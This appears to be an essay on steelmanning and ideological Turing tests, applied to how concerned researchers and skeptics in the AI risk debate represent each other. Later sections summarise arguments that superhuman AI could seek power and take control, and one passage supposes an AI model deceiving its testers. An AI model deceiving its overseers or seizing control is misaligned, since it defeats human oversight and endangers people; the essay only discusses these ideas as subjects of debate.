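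Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the problem is common. A commenter on Dybdahl (2024), *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning*, describes an exercise in which the American philosopher Peter Boghossian asks two people on opposite sides of an issue to write down their best reason and then guess what the other wrote. The guesses are usually wrong. Boghossian also asks whether a wrong guess is at least a better reason than the one written down, and the commenter can't remember anyone saying yes. People may prefer their own reasons to a stranger's, though, even when the stranger's are better.

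In his post, Cornelius Dybdahl also argues that steelmen fail because of what the critic has already rejected. In a long dispute, a critic will already have considered most of the arguments he can think of on the spot, and since he still disagrees, even the best of them must have left him unconvinced. If he assumes that his opponent is making that best argument, he is assuming that the opponent has nothing that could persuade him, which is the opposite of charity. This is right about arguments the critic already knows, but it doesn't cover those he might find by reading for a week. A good steelman can also make him less confident without converting him. Still, Dybdahl's argument suggests that a critic should listen first, because the opponent may have a reason that would never have occurred to him.

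Davis also sees his side's defeat as a sign of decline. He quotes Steven Kaas, who told readers in 2008 that people who want to produce truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them. Less than a decade later, Yudkowsky called steelmanning people bad, which Davis considers a complete inversion. But in the same message, Yudkowsky allowed that people might want to think up better arguments themselves, and asked them not to involve the other person. That still leaves room for much of what Kaas recommended. Yudkowsky and Davis disagree mainly about whether to make the repairs in front of the opponent. Davis favors doing so because he thinks two people who know different things can correct each other.

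Addison's defense is more about what a person can learn from an opponent. Suppose he dislikes dogs, and a friend who notices that he is sad tells him to get one. If he tries to reproduce the friend's reasoning, he will focus on how joyful dogs are and remain unconvinced. If he focuses on the part he finds strongest, that the dog lies beside the friend and makes the house feel less empty, he may realize that he should get a cat. The friend never argued for a cat and might not like the idea.

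The example works because Addison doesn't owe his friend a rebuttal. A skeptic who took the best part of the case for AI risk and concluded that companies need better cybersecurity might have learned something useful, but he wouldn't have answered the people who fear extinction, and Addison hardly claims otherwise. He compares a steelman to fan fiction of someone's idea and tells people to say clearly when they are writing it. He recommends trying to pass the other person's ideological Turing test during the conversation and steelmanning in private afterwards.

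The experiments by Catapano and colleagues give private steelmanning some support, since imagining oneself as an opponent made people less receptive to the opponent's view. But it isn't obvious that the critic should build the argument himself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *In favor of steelmanning* asks why anyone steelmanning for his own benefit wouldn't simply look up stronger versions. Caplan (Econlib, 2015) thought people most often end up with a straw man because they assume that a view's best defenders are scarcely better than its ordinary ones, and so never look for them. In an old dispute, the published arguments will usually be stronger than any the critic could invent in an afternoon. In a newer dispute, such as the one over AI, the best argument may not be in print, so the critic has to try to build it.

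Addison also admits that he often stops at a steelman because passing the other side's test is harder. A critic who wants to answer a particular opponent therefore has reason to try the test first. Several commenters on Davis's post found both exercises useful but couldn't say which was more normal, and no one on either side had counted how often each was used.

### Whether steelmanning condescends

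Clint's harshest complaint is that a steelmanner presumes to tell someone the correct version of his own argument. He thinks steelmanning assumes that the opponent is inferior and that the critic already knows the best arguments for a position. An argument that looks weak may turn out to be strong once the critic tries to refute it, so the critic can't rank the arguments before the exchange is over. Clint also argues that straw men are wrong because they misrepresent people, and that misrepresenting someone flatteringly is wrong for the same reason. He recommends writing the best case for a view as practice when no particular opponent is involved.

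Henderson goes further and says that a steelmanner implicitly accuses his opponent of bad faith. If he answers a weak argument for raising the minimum wage by supplying a better one, he treats his opponent as someone who wants the increase whatever the reasons and is looking for a way to justify it. That would be a bias accusation in the sense used throughout the AI debate, made by someone who thinks he is being fair. Henderson adds that the better argument may encourage the fault it implies, because the opponent can adopt it without asking why he believed the conclusion.

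Henderson's inference doesn't always hold. One of his commenters replied that people often feel a conclusion is right before they can say why, and the improved argument may be what they were trying to say. Someone who argues badly may also have been in a hurry. But the opponent can't see the critic's motives and may feel insulted even if the critic meant no insult. Henderson recalls a talk about 20 years earlier where a man in the audience made a weak objection. The man was nodding along to the answer when a friend of Henderson's interrupted to say that there were better arguments and Henderson should deal with those. The man then seemed to lose interest, though Henderson admits he can't prove that the interruption was the cause.

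The same thing can happen on either side of the debate over AI. A concerned researcher may tell a skeptic that the respectable form of his doubt is about timing, when the skeptic thinks superintelligence is impossible. A skeptic may tell someone afraid of extinction that the sensible core of his fear is corporate power. Each has built an argument from what he cares about rather than what his opponent cares about. A commenter on Dybdahl's post describes how someone who favors a policy because it promotes one value can "steelman" the rival policy as a way of promoting the same value, find that it does this badly, and declare the matter settled, although the rival's supporters wanted something else.

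Steelmanning someone's argument can also lead to accusations against their critics. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), call the misuse of improved arguments the "iron man." In one of their examples, Eric Cantor, a leading Republican congressman, denied on television that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor with the more defensible claim that tax rates were much lower when Reagan's cuts were done, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. Improving Cantor's argument in this way misrepresented Stahl's, turning it into a straw man.

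Aikin and Casey think it is often worth improving an opponent's case, because people get closer to the truth by arguing with a strong opponent, even one they have to construct. They consider it a fallacy when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when it would take time away from more important questions, when answering it would encourage the speaker to make more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics look as though they had attacked a straw man. The last problem can arise in any public dispute over AI risk. If someone refutes the plain appeal to history and a bystander replies with the argument from smaller disasters, the bystander has moved the debate forward. But if he adds that the critic should have known skeptics meant this all along, he wrongly accuses the critic of distorting their argument.

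Some of the offense is a matter of wording. Smith, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, has heard people announce a steelman in a tone that implies believers need help because they are stupid or crazy. He prefers to describe the exercise as answering the argument you agree with most, which allows for the possibility that the critic may misjudge which argument is strongest. Someone replied that condescension is still a fatal objection to steelmanning, because the exercise leads people to invent a person who might hold a view when they could be connecting with someone who does. Smith's wording removes the insult but leaves that problem, which matters only if the critic wants to reach a particular person.

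Yudkowsky suggests that the critic say he disagrees with the opponent's reason for a claim but accepts the claim because of another argument, and then ask whether that is enough to move on. The critic must be ready for the opponent to say no because the original reason matters later in the opponent's case. This approach keeps it clear whose argument is whose without accusing anyone.

Asking permission isn't a complete safeguard. Dybdahl describes exchanging hundreds of emails over several months with someone who kept proposing improved versions of his argument, which he kept correcting. We have only his account, but he says such an exchange can get worse as it goes on, because each time he insists on the original, the other person thinks he is choosing the weaker argument and trusts his judgment less. After a couple of refusals, the critic would do better to set aside his own version, restate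 the argument as the opponent gave it, and ask what he has got wrong.

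## What a pass or a failure says about bias

Someone who calls an opponent biased may mean that the opponent doesn't know the other side's reasons. They may also mean that he knows those reasons but weighs them unfairly, for instance by holding evidence he dislikes to a much higher standard. Or they may mean that his view comes from his interests or his circle, and that he would hold it whatever the reasons were. A concerned researcher could make all three charges against the same skeptic: he hasn't read the arguments, he skimmed a few only to look for holes, and he believes what everyone at his company believes.

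Self-interest can cause ignorance, since someone whose salary depends on a view has a motive not to read the case against it. But the two charges call for different evidence. An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state the other side's reasons, so it bears directly only on the charge of ignorance. Brand and colleagues, who offer their test as a measure of open-mindedness, accept that mimicry can't show what the mimic believes. They call mimicry necessary, though not sufficient, for productive disagreement.

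A person who explains the other side's views by accusing them of bias would also fail the test. *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, by the philosopher Michael Hannon, gives the example of a Democrat who says that Republicans voted for Donald Trump because they are stupid. The Democrat would fail because no Republican would give that reason.

### How much a pass should change an accuser's mind

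Suppose an accuser is 60% confident that an opponent misunderstands his side's reasons. Suppose also that 30% of people who misunderstand them would pass the test, and 70% of people who understand them. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100 such opponents, 60 misunderstand, and 18 of those pass. The other 40 understand, and 28 of those pass. So 18 of the 46 who pass misunderstand, and after a pass the accuser's confidence should fall to 18/46, or about 0.39. In general, if M stands for misunderstanding and U for understanding,

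P(M | pass) = P(pass | M) × P(M) / [P(pass | M) × P(M) + P(pass | U) × P(U)]

The next table applies the same formula to other cases. The accuser's confidence starts at 0.6 in every row.

| What the accuser suspects | Pass rate if he is right | Pass rate if he is wrong | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent misunderstands (demanding test) | 30% | 70% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
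| Opponent misunderstands (test of familiar slogans) | 50% | 55% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Opponent weighs reasons unfairly | 60% | 62% | 0.59 | 0.61 |

If people can pass the test by repeating well-known slogans, those who understand the view have hardly any advantage, and a pass is almost no evidence against the accusation of bias. The same is true in the bottom row, however demanding the test is, because a person can state a reason without giving it its due weight. A trial lawyer, for example, learns the other side's best points in order to defeat them. People who have spent years looking for flaws in a view might even pass more often than fair-minded people who have spent an afternoon on it.

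The success of strong partisans in the 2019 study offers some support for treating those two rates as nearly equal. Strong partisans plausibly weigh political evidence less fairly, though the researchers didn't measure this. If they do, the unfairness didn't show up in their imitations.

A pass can strengthen the charge of unfairness by weakening the charge of misunderstanding. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his opponent misunderstands, a 0.35 chance that he understands but weighs the reasons unfairly, and a 0.05 chance that he understands and weighs them fairly. With the pass rates from the top row, a pass changes these figures to about 0.39, 0.53 and 0.08. By his own estimates, the accuser now has good grounds to think his opponent unfair. Partisans who overestimate what their opponents know end up in the same position.

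### Caplan's two inferences

Caplan thinks that passing the test is a sign of objectivity as well as understanding. In the same 2011 post on Econlib, he argues that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree with it, and more likely to be correct if almost everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing. He gives free trade as an example of the second case. He adds that the criterion is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

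Brand and colleagues give a reason to prefer the ideological Turing test to the usual measures of open-mindedness, which ask people whether they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Few people want to describe themselves as closed-minded, and a 2020 analysis that Brand and colleagues cite found no set of items on a widely used 41-item scale that could validly rank people. Nobody can pass an ideological Turing test just by claiming to be open-minded. But Brand and colleagues also describe an open-minded person as one who listens to contrary evidence and is willing to change his mind because of it, and stating an opponent's reasons does not demonstrate either trait.

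A person who can explain the view he rejects has rejected the view itself, not the caricature that someone who can't explain it may have in mind. But his rejection is evidence against the view only if people like him reject false views more often than true ones. Suppose people who pass reject 80% of false views and 20% of true ones. Then one such rejection should lower a listener's confidence in a view from 0.5 to 0.2. If their interests lead them to reject 80% of both, the rejection shouldn't change the listener's confidence. So Caplan's inference about truth works only if the people who pass are free of the other two kinds of bias, and passing doesn't show that they are.

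Anyone applying the inference also has to count the converts. Suppose 100 people learn to explain a view and 90 of them come to accept it. The ten holdouts would all pass the test as impostors, and an observer who looked only at them would rate the view poorly, even though it rates very well by Caplan's other criterion. Libresco, for example, was a holdout when she passed as a Christian in 2011, but she later converted.

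When both sides pass, the inference counts against both views, so it favors neither. Mastroianni, writing on Experimental History, draws a more limited conclusion from his partisans' success. He thinks it suggests that America's political troubles are not one big misunderstanding, and that the two parties may disagree on substance and know it.

In a comment under Caplan's post, David Friedman drew the lesson that someone who can't argue the other side about as well as its supporters shouldn't be too confident of his own views. This lesson, which is closer to Mill's, is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that people who pass are fair. It assumes only that someone who doesn't know the opposing case may have missed a good argument.

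### People who pass for other reasons

The economist Noah Smith argued in "Against the Ideological Turing Test" (2014), a post on his blog Noahpinion, that people can pass the test without understanding anything. An ideology, in his view, has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorize them. He compares such an impostor to the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook.

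His example is Austrian economics, which builds on the axiom that humans act. If asked why anyone must accept this, he could reply that the statement "humans act" is itself an action, so whoever denies it contradicts himself. He took this answer from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school, and says it makes no sense to him. But he thinks that if he reworded it, an Austrian judge might well pick him as the real Austrian over a sincere one who had studied the website less carefully.

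One reader replied that the same complaint applies to almost every exam, since students can write down memorized answers. Another said that mathematics professors therefore include a question altered enough that memorization won't help. A judge could likewise ask the supposed Austrian about a case that the website doesn't discuss. Noah Smith's objection is therefore strongest against short written tests with predictable questions, the kind people have mostly run.

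A third reader denied that there was a gap between passing and understanding. He argued that if reciting the right lines is enough to reproduce an ideology, then the ideology consists of nothing more, and the reciter understands it as well as anyone. Noah Smith answered that an ideology is much easier to fake than a mind, so passing would still be a trick. He also asked what to make of someone who passes and then says he understood nothing. If understanding is defined as passing, that person must be wrong about himself. It seems better to treat a pass as evidence of understanding, whether strong or weak.

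Noah Smith's real-life example is the Sokal hoax, in which the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical paper in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. Two readers objected that the editors said they had found the paper dated but wanted it because a physicist had written it, an account Smith evidently didn't believe. If the account is true, Sokal passed as a sympathetic outsider, which is easier than passing as a colleague.

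Caplan's *Sokal 2.0 as Ideological Turing Test* (FEE, 2018) discusses a larger hoax. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian spent ten months writing 20 bogus papers for journals in fields they despised, such as gender studies. One paper blamed the danger of superintelligent AI on masculinist and imperialist programming. Journals had accepted seven of the papers by the time the three had to reveal the hoax. Caplan was deeply impressed, but asked whether the result reflected the hoaxers' ability or the weakness of the fields. He concluded that the fields had low standards, because the hoaxers had needed only about 13 days per paper.

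He may be right, but the hoaxers' speed is weak evidence for it. Seven acceptances out of 20 mean little without the acceptance rate for sincere papers at the same journals. The political theorist Jacob Levy, whom Caplan quotes, objected that academic publishing presumes honesty, so people who set out to defraud it will sometimes succeed. The editors didn't know that impostors were present, as judges in an ideological Turing test do. Caplan doesn't conclude that the hoaxers must have been objective about the fields they had imitated so well, although his 2011 post would suggest it.

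Former believers and gifted storytellers pose a different problem, because they do understand the view. One of Caplan's commenters, a libertarian who used to be a socialist, was sure he could state the socialist arguments but doubted he could still make them persuasive. Another mentioned Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction writer and self-described Trotskyist whose libertarian characters argue so convincingly that a libertarian society has given two of his novels its annual award. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan by telephone, and a white colleague played him at meetings in person. According to Experimental History, by the end of the investigation the local chapter wanted to put him in charge.

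None of these people would deserve a charge of ignorance. But the socialist knew the arguments because he had once believed them, and Stallworth succeeded partly because he was good at undercover work. We can't tell from either fact how fairly they weighed the reasons. Stallworth could have weighed the Klan's reasons fairly and found none of them good.

### What a failure shows

A failure on the demanding test in the table raises the accuser's confidence that his opponent misunderstands from 0.6 to 0.78, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people who understand a view also fail. *Intellectual Turing Test Results* is a blogger's report on ozymandias's contest over social justice politics. The blogger came second among the supporters who posed as critics, with 75% of readers believing him. He obviously understood his own opinions too, but among the sincere entries by supporters, his tied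 for the one readers thought most likely to be fake. He put this down to having written it briefly and in a hurry.

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 90% of people who understand a view would pass, along with 60% of people who don't. If an accuser is 60% confident that someone doesn't understand the view, a pass lowers that confidence only to 50%, but a failure raises it to 86%. Someone accused of ignorance should therefore take a hard test to clear himself, while an accuser trying to prove the charge should offer an easy one.

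Not knowing an opponent's reasons is sometimes reasonable. A commenter on Econlib pointed out that he doesn't need to find the division by zero in a proof that one equals five, because he already knows the conclusion is false. A second commenter replied that, as a convinced liberal, he had once dismissed conservatism and libertarianism this way, and that he changed his views only when he stopped. The shortcut is safe in arithmetic because anyone can check the conclusion without the proof, but neither camp in the AI debate can check its conclusion like that.

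Some views also take a long time to learn. According to Physics World, the sociologist Harry Collins spent so long among physicists searching for gravitational waves that he could essentially pass as one of them. A critic of their work who hadn't spent that time would probably fail the test, even if he was fair-minded. A person who can't make sense of a view may also conclude that it makes none. Hannon, following the philosopher Olivia Bailey, warns against this, because the limits of someone's imagination have nothing to do with whether the other person is right.

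Most accusations of failure are made without any test. Noah Smith complains that telling opponents they couldn't pass one is a grand way of calling them too dumb to understand. He thinks the accuser is often demanding that an opponent adopt the accuser's terms and premises before arguing. He still approves of people who try harder to understand their opponents because they want to be able to pass.

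### When one side scores higher

If a test confirmed Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals, his explanation that liberals are more open-minded would still need separate evidence.

Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, expects a difference in the other direction among scholars and, like Caplan, attributes it to exposure, not character. He thinks that outside the universities both sides often know little of each other's arguments. One of Caplan's commenters, an American Jew, was certain he could pose as a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pose as Jews, but he expected this advantage to shrink among people who argue for a living. Brand and colleagues looked for a minority advantage in their data and found none, so exposure may matter less than these writers suppose.

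Some views are also harder to imitate than others. A reader of Noahpinion thought that a believer in UFOs could easily pass as a skeptic by saying that nobody has produced good evidence, whereas a skeptic would have to learn the believers' stories. In that case, the people who are probably wrong would score higher. A commenter on Caplan's post suspected that Krugman was right for a similar reason. He argued that free-market theories are tightly stated, while the Keynesian story is often murky and so harder for an outsider to reproduce. A view with many incompatible versions is harder still, since an impostor has to choose one and know its particular assumptions.

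These differences would complicate any comparison between the concerned and the skeptics. Hardly anyone grows up worrying about superintelligence, so many of the concerned were once unworried and might pass as skeptics, just as a former socialist can pass as a socialist. A skeptic posing as one of the concerned would have to learn an unfamiliar vocabulary. The concerned could therefore do better without being fairer. Caplan's rule of comparing people from the same field would help a little, and comparing people who had spent similar amounts of time on the question would help more.

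### A biased person can be right

Proving that an opponent is biased doesn't show that the opponent's view is false. Suppose an AI executive would call his company's model safe 95% of the time whether or not it was. A listener who thought there was an even chance that the model was safe should still think so after hearing him. His word would be evidence of danger only if he were more likely to call the model safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe. If he also gives an argument, other people can check it without trusting him.

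Unfair weighing of evidence also doesn't show that a conclusion is wrong. A juror who ignores every point in a defendant's favor out of dislike may still vote to convict a guilty man. Weighing can also look unfair when it is partly reasonable. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* attributes confirmation bias to several partly rational effects, including people's different starting beliefs. For example, if an AI model deceives its testers, someone who already expects catastrophe will see a warning, while someone who doesn't may suspect a badly designed test.

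Bias does matter when people treat the number who hold a view as evidence for it. If 40 employees believe something because they learned it from each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of 40 people who reached the same view separately. The same is true of skeptics who learned their doubts from each other.

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) uses "debunking" for the common practice of dismissing what people report by attributing biases to them. Debunking lets a person stay confident when others disagree, because their disagreement no longer counts as evidence. Ballantyne argues that debunking is often unreasonable once we see what it demands and how people judge bias. People readily see bias in others and miss it in themselves, so feeling that the other side is biased is a poor reason to ignore them. Ballantyne concludes that we may have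 to become less confident in our own views, and that we need principled methods for assessing bias in ourselves as well as in others. An ideological Turing test might be one such method for checking a charge of ignorance.

### Whether understanding opponents is worth having anyway

Hannon's defense of the exercise doesn't depend on its making anyone's views more accurate. He thinks political discussion often fails to do that, because like-minded groups drift toward more extreme positions and people reason badly about issues that touch their identity. Discussion can still help people see why an opponent's choice makes sense to the opponent, even if the choice is a mistake. In Hannon's example, to understand why a man named Harris voted for Trump, we have to find out what Harris saw as good about it. Hannon renames Caplan's test the "political turing test" and recommends it as a rough check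 on whether we have succeeded.

He expects this understanding to reduce contempt, making it easier to cooperate with and learn from people who think differently. Some of these benefits are moral, but he argues that others are intellectual. *The Epistemic Aims of Democracy* similarly counts empathetic understanding, along with evidence and intellectual virtue, among the goods other than truth that can have political value.

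Hannon's hardest case is Sheela, whose elitist parents taught her that the knowledgeable should rule. Suppose they were right. Hannon would still want her to try to see the question as supporters of democracy do, even if it made her beliefs less accurate, because it would work against complacency. One could reply that complacency is bad mainly because it usually leads people into error, so the reason to avoid it is still mostly a concern for truth. Hannon admits that his argument may depend partly on the value of truth, and says it doesn't much matter to him whether it does.

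Understanding also has risks. Hannon thinks it is hard to keep empathizing with someone's outlook without coming to see it as somewhat appropriate, and he worries about people who try this with terrorists. The experiment by Gamba and colleagues gives this worry some support in a milder setting. Students who argued for a position they rejected shifted toward it, and because the researchers chose those students at random, the shift can't be a sign that the position deserved it.

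Hannon considers the objection that we may be unable to find out why someone holds a view, since the person may not know himself. He replies, drawing on the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, that this is easier if a single widespread distortion, such as class interest, shapes many people's views. But then "understanding" an opponent means tracing his view to a bias he wouldn't acknowledge. A skeptic who attributed people's fear of AI to an attraction to apocalyptic ideas could claim in this sense to understand them, but he would fail the ideological Turing test Hannon recommends if he gave that explanation.

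## Attempts by participants in the AI risk debate

Nobody appears to have run a blind ideological Turing test on AI risk with impostors and judges from both camps. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought concerned and skeptical forecasters together, but its aim was to find the cruxes of their disagreement. Otherwise, participants have described each other's views in forum threads, podcasts and essays, and have seldom asked the people they described whether the descriptions were accurate.

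### Explaining Yann LeCun

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked for help understanding LeCun, then Meta's head of AI. The user said most of LeCun's recent posts seemed to miss the actual arguments for concern, but found it hard to believe he didn't know them, since so many people had explained them to him over the years. The user wanted someone who had read more of LeCun's writing to explain his position in terms that people familiar with the case for concern would understand.

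A commenter collected some of LeCun's posts and interpreted each one. LeCun had written that AI alignment, or getting AI to do what people want, would be manageable, but that any claim about it was speculation until someone had a design for human-level AI. He compared the discussion to worrying about airliner safety in 1890. He expected engineers to treat AI like other technologies, trying a prototype on a small scale and fixing its problems before deploying it widely. He also passed on points from the computer scientist Julian Togelius, including that intelligence doesn't immediately make something want to take over, and that something dumb but specialized can kill something smarter, as a virus can kill a person.

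The posts show that LeCun accepts alignment as a problem that needs solving. The commenter's interpretations are less certain. He took the remark about taking over as a rejection of instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would seek power because power would help it reach that goal. LeCun may have meant that, or only that intelligent things aren't naturally domineering. The thread gave no way to tell which, because the summary was for people who already knew the case for concern, and no skeptic had to approve it.

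The same ambiguity contributes to the complaint that LeCun attacks a straw man. He has called equating intelligence with dominance "the main fallacy of the whole debate," and pointed out that the smartest humans don't dominate the others. Many people who worry about AI risk reply that their argument relies on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an AI to like dominating anyone. The journalist Tom Chivers was among those who found LeCun's treatment of this frustrating.

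One LessWrong user defended LeCun, saying that hardly anyone in AI safety makes the argument he attacks, but many members of the public do imagine AI with human drives. The user suggested that LeCun may think it more urgent to answer them, and that if he answered only the best arguments, he might lose the political battle to the worst ones. Someone replied that LeCun was still attacking a straw man when he aimed the criticism at Yudkowsky personally. Another user doubted that he was holding anything back, since he seemed to regard the whole worry as fringe extremism. None of them cited LeCun's own account of whom he was answering, so both the defense and the accusation were guesses about his motives.

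In 2026 the defender added in a note that the idea of AIs with humanlike psychological traits had turned out to be more accurate than people expected, because developers train models on most of the internet. If so, LeCun's target is now less of a straw man, but his argument is also weaker, since a model that learns from human writing might pick up a human desire for dominance.

LeCun has also described the views of people concerned about AI risk. According to *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he said that neither Yoshua Bengio nor Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award, expected AI to kill us. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the same conversation by quoting both men. Bengio had written that not even leading experts can be certain that people won't use such tools in ways "that would be catastrophic to society," and Hinton had said it was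 "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

Quotations are a much better check than guesses about motive, but these don't quite refute LeCun. A person can think extinction is possible without expecting it, and Aaronson acknowledged many civilizational risks short of extinction. LeCun's statement may have been literally true but still given the false impression that two famous colleagues weren't worried.

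### Looking for cruxes after the Munk debate

In the 2023 Munk debate, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. A researcher concerned about AI risk later wrote a LessWrong post about how the two sides had talked past each other, and hoped skeptics would find it interesting and "not-too-annoying."

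He thought all four debaters kept shifting from whether the threat exists to when it might arrive or what governments should do. He pointed out that he can consider alcoholism a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition. He also criticized his own side, saying that Bengio had come close to conceding that there is no need to worry unless dangerous AI is less than 20 years away.

LeCun had argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, and a reader asked whether this meant he agreed that there was a problem to solve. The researcher answered with a parody. If everyone jumped off a cliff at once, humanity would die out, but nobody calls this an existential risk or campaigns against it, because it isn't going to happen. He suggested that LeCun sees AI extinction in roughly this way, as something that normal behavior and institutions will prevent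 without special effort. The explanation is good because it makes LeCun's position sound natural.

The researcher's proposed cruxes are more doubtful. He thought the biggest source of his disagreement with LeCun was LeCun's belief that he knows, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. The researcher had technical reasons to expect that design to produce an AI with no regard for people, and he predicted that if LeCun accepted them, many of LeCun's other arguments would go away. But LeCun also holds that engineers find and fix faults as they build, so he could accept that his design was faulty and expect the prototype to reveal the fault. The real crux would then be whether people will get to correct their mistakes. LeCun could have said which crux was the real one, but only the post's readers were asked to judge.

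The researcher listed propositions he would try to persuade Mitchell of. One was that nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away. Another was that something can threaten extinction even if no tested mathematical model predicts it. He argued that people would be right to worry without a model if astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching.

He was least patient with Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Although he had assumed in the post that all four debaters were sincere, he made a bias accusation about this argument in the comments. He said he didn't think Mitchell was trying in good faith to work out which problems deserve priority, and suggested that such arguments are partly about the status of rival groups, which people usually cover up with rationalizations.

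### Rehearsing Robin Hanson

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, debated the economist Robin Hanson in July 2024. Of the participants described here, only Shapira had named the ideological Turing test as his method and imitated his opponent beforehand. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, he puts his own probability of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at less than 1%.

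Before the debate, Shapira read nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and practiced arguing as him. He admits in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that this "wasn't quite enough" to anticipate Hanson's answers. He says he can soon improvise most guests' positions as well as they can, because they hold only a few beliefs about AI and are often thinking about his questions for the first time. Hanson, however, had a study or a supporting belief ready for each question.

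Hanson extrapolated from how fast machines have been taking over people's jobs and said that human-level AI might be a century away. He denied that humans and apes differ along a single scale of intelligence. He argued that humans got ahead because they copy each other well enough for a culture to collect and spread innovations. Shapira was surprised by Hanson's answer that apes would have had exponential economic growth if they had been better at copying one another, and asks how an ape that copied physicists perfectly could invent relativity.

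He spent five hours on the recording afterwards and thought he listened about twice as closely as he had during the conversation. He still writes that he doesn't get why Hanson is so reluctant to talk about general intelligence. He could list Hanson's beliefs, but he evidently couldn't see why a reasonable person would hold some of them, and so couldn't have answered new questions as Hanson would.

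Shapira's test was harder than most ideological Turing tests. Judges usually ask whether an entry could have come from someone who holds the view, whereas Shapira was trying to predict the answers of one man with unusual opinions. He deserves credit for reporting that he fell short. But his claims that he can do it with other guests and that the debate found the main cruxes rest on his own judgment.

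The cruxes he names are whether a single mind could become vastly better than humanity at achieving goals, and whether economic data would give enough warning. Hanson reaches his low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of seven assumptions that a catastrophe would need. If each had a 50% chance and all were independent, the chance of all seven would be

0.5⁷ = 1/128 ≈ 0.8%

Shapira calls Hanson's argument "a known trick" because its assumptions aren't independent. If an AI had improved a thousandfold and its goals conflicted with ours, for example, people would probably have failed to monitor it. If, to use invented numbers, the first two assumptions each had an independent 50% chance and each of the other five had a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all seven would be 0.5² × 0.9⁵, or about 15%. Hanson could accept that correction and still give a low estimate if he thinks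 a sudden leap by a single AI is very unlikely, which supports Shapira's view that the likelihood of such a leap is a crux. Calling the argument a trick obscures that disagreement, since it suggests that Hanson was trying to fool someone.

### Counterarguments written by the concerned

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, sets out the argument for concern before listing the gaps she sees in it. The argument, which she based on many conversations among people worried about AI risk, has three steps. Superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals. Achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they would be able to take control.

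One gap concerns what it means to pursue a goal. A perfect maximizer would try to control everything that might help, but a real system could pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines AIs that try to make Walmart profitable through strategic plans and business forecasts, but don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers didn't mean them to behave that way.

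Another gap concerns the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI that missed one would create a worthless future. Grace replies that a human face also looks wrong without a nose, but image generators almost never leave the nose out. They learn from examples, whereas a child drawing from memory may forget a feature. A system that learned values as well as it learned faces might make only small errors. She also describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which gives readers something to check.

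About a year later, a commenter in an online discussion complained that there was little good criticism of the case for AI risk. A reviewer they respected had recommended three short critical works, by Grace, by the AI researcher David Krueger, and by LeCun with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The commenter noted that Grace and Krueger were AI safety people "playing devil's advocate," and took LeCun's presence in the top three as a sign that the rest must be poor.

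Grace wrote that these were arguments that had occurred to her, that she hadn't surveyed other people's, and that she might think a particular gap could be filled. This is steelmanning in the sense of looking for the best case, regardless of who has made it, and she anticipated at least one argument that skeptics later made. Describing the world where the gap about values matters, she wrote, "We basically get what we trained for." Three years later, skeptics at the company Mechanize made almost the same point against Yudkowsky, in nearly the same words.

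Still, the complaint has some merit. Someone who read only Grace would learn that AI might absorb human values from data, but could easily miss how much weight LeCun puts on ordinary engineering, or Hanson on culture. Readers concerned about AI risk might also think they had read their opponents' case when they had read only the doubts of someone on their own side.

### Skeptics describing the concerned

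The Mechanize essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the most thorough account by skeptics of a view held by people concerned about AI risk. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to answer critics who said their work would destroy the world, but could find no standard argument shared by the AI safety community. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the closest to one.

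They summarize the book as arguing that AIs trained by methods like today's will have alien preferences and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They quote the book repeatedly but object that it offers parables instead of evidence. They think the misbehavior it does cite, such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler," looks human rather than alien. They also reject its comparison of AI training with evolution, because evolution could shape human motives only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science, though they say it would be unfair to dismiss its authors simply as religious leaders.

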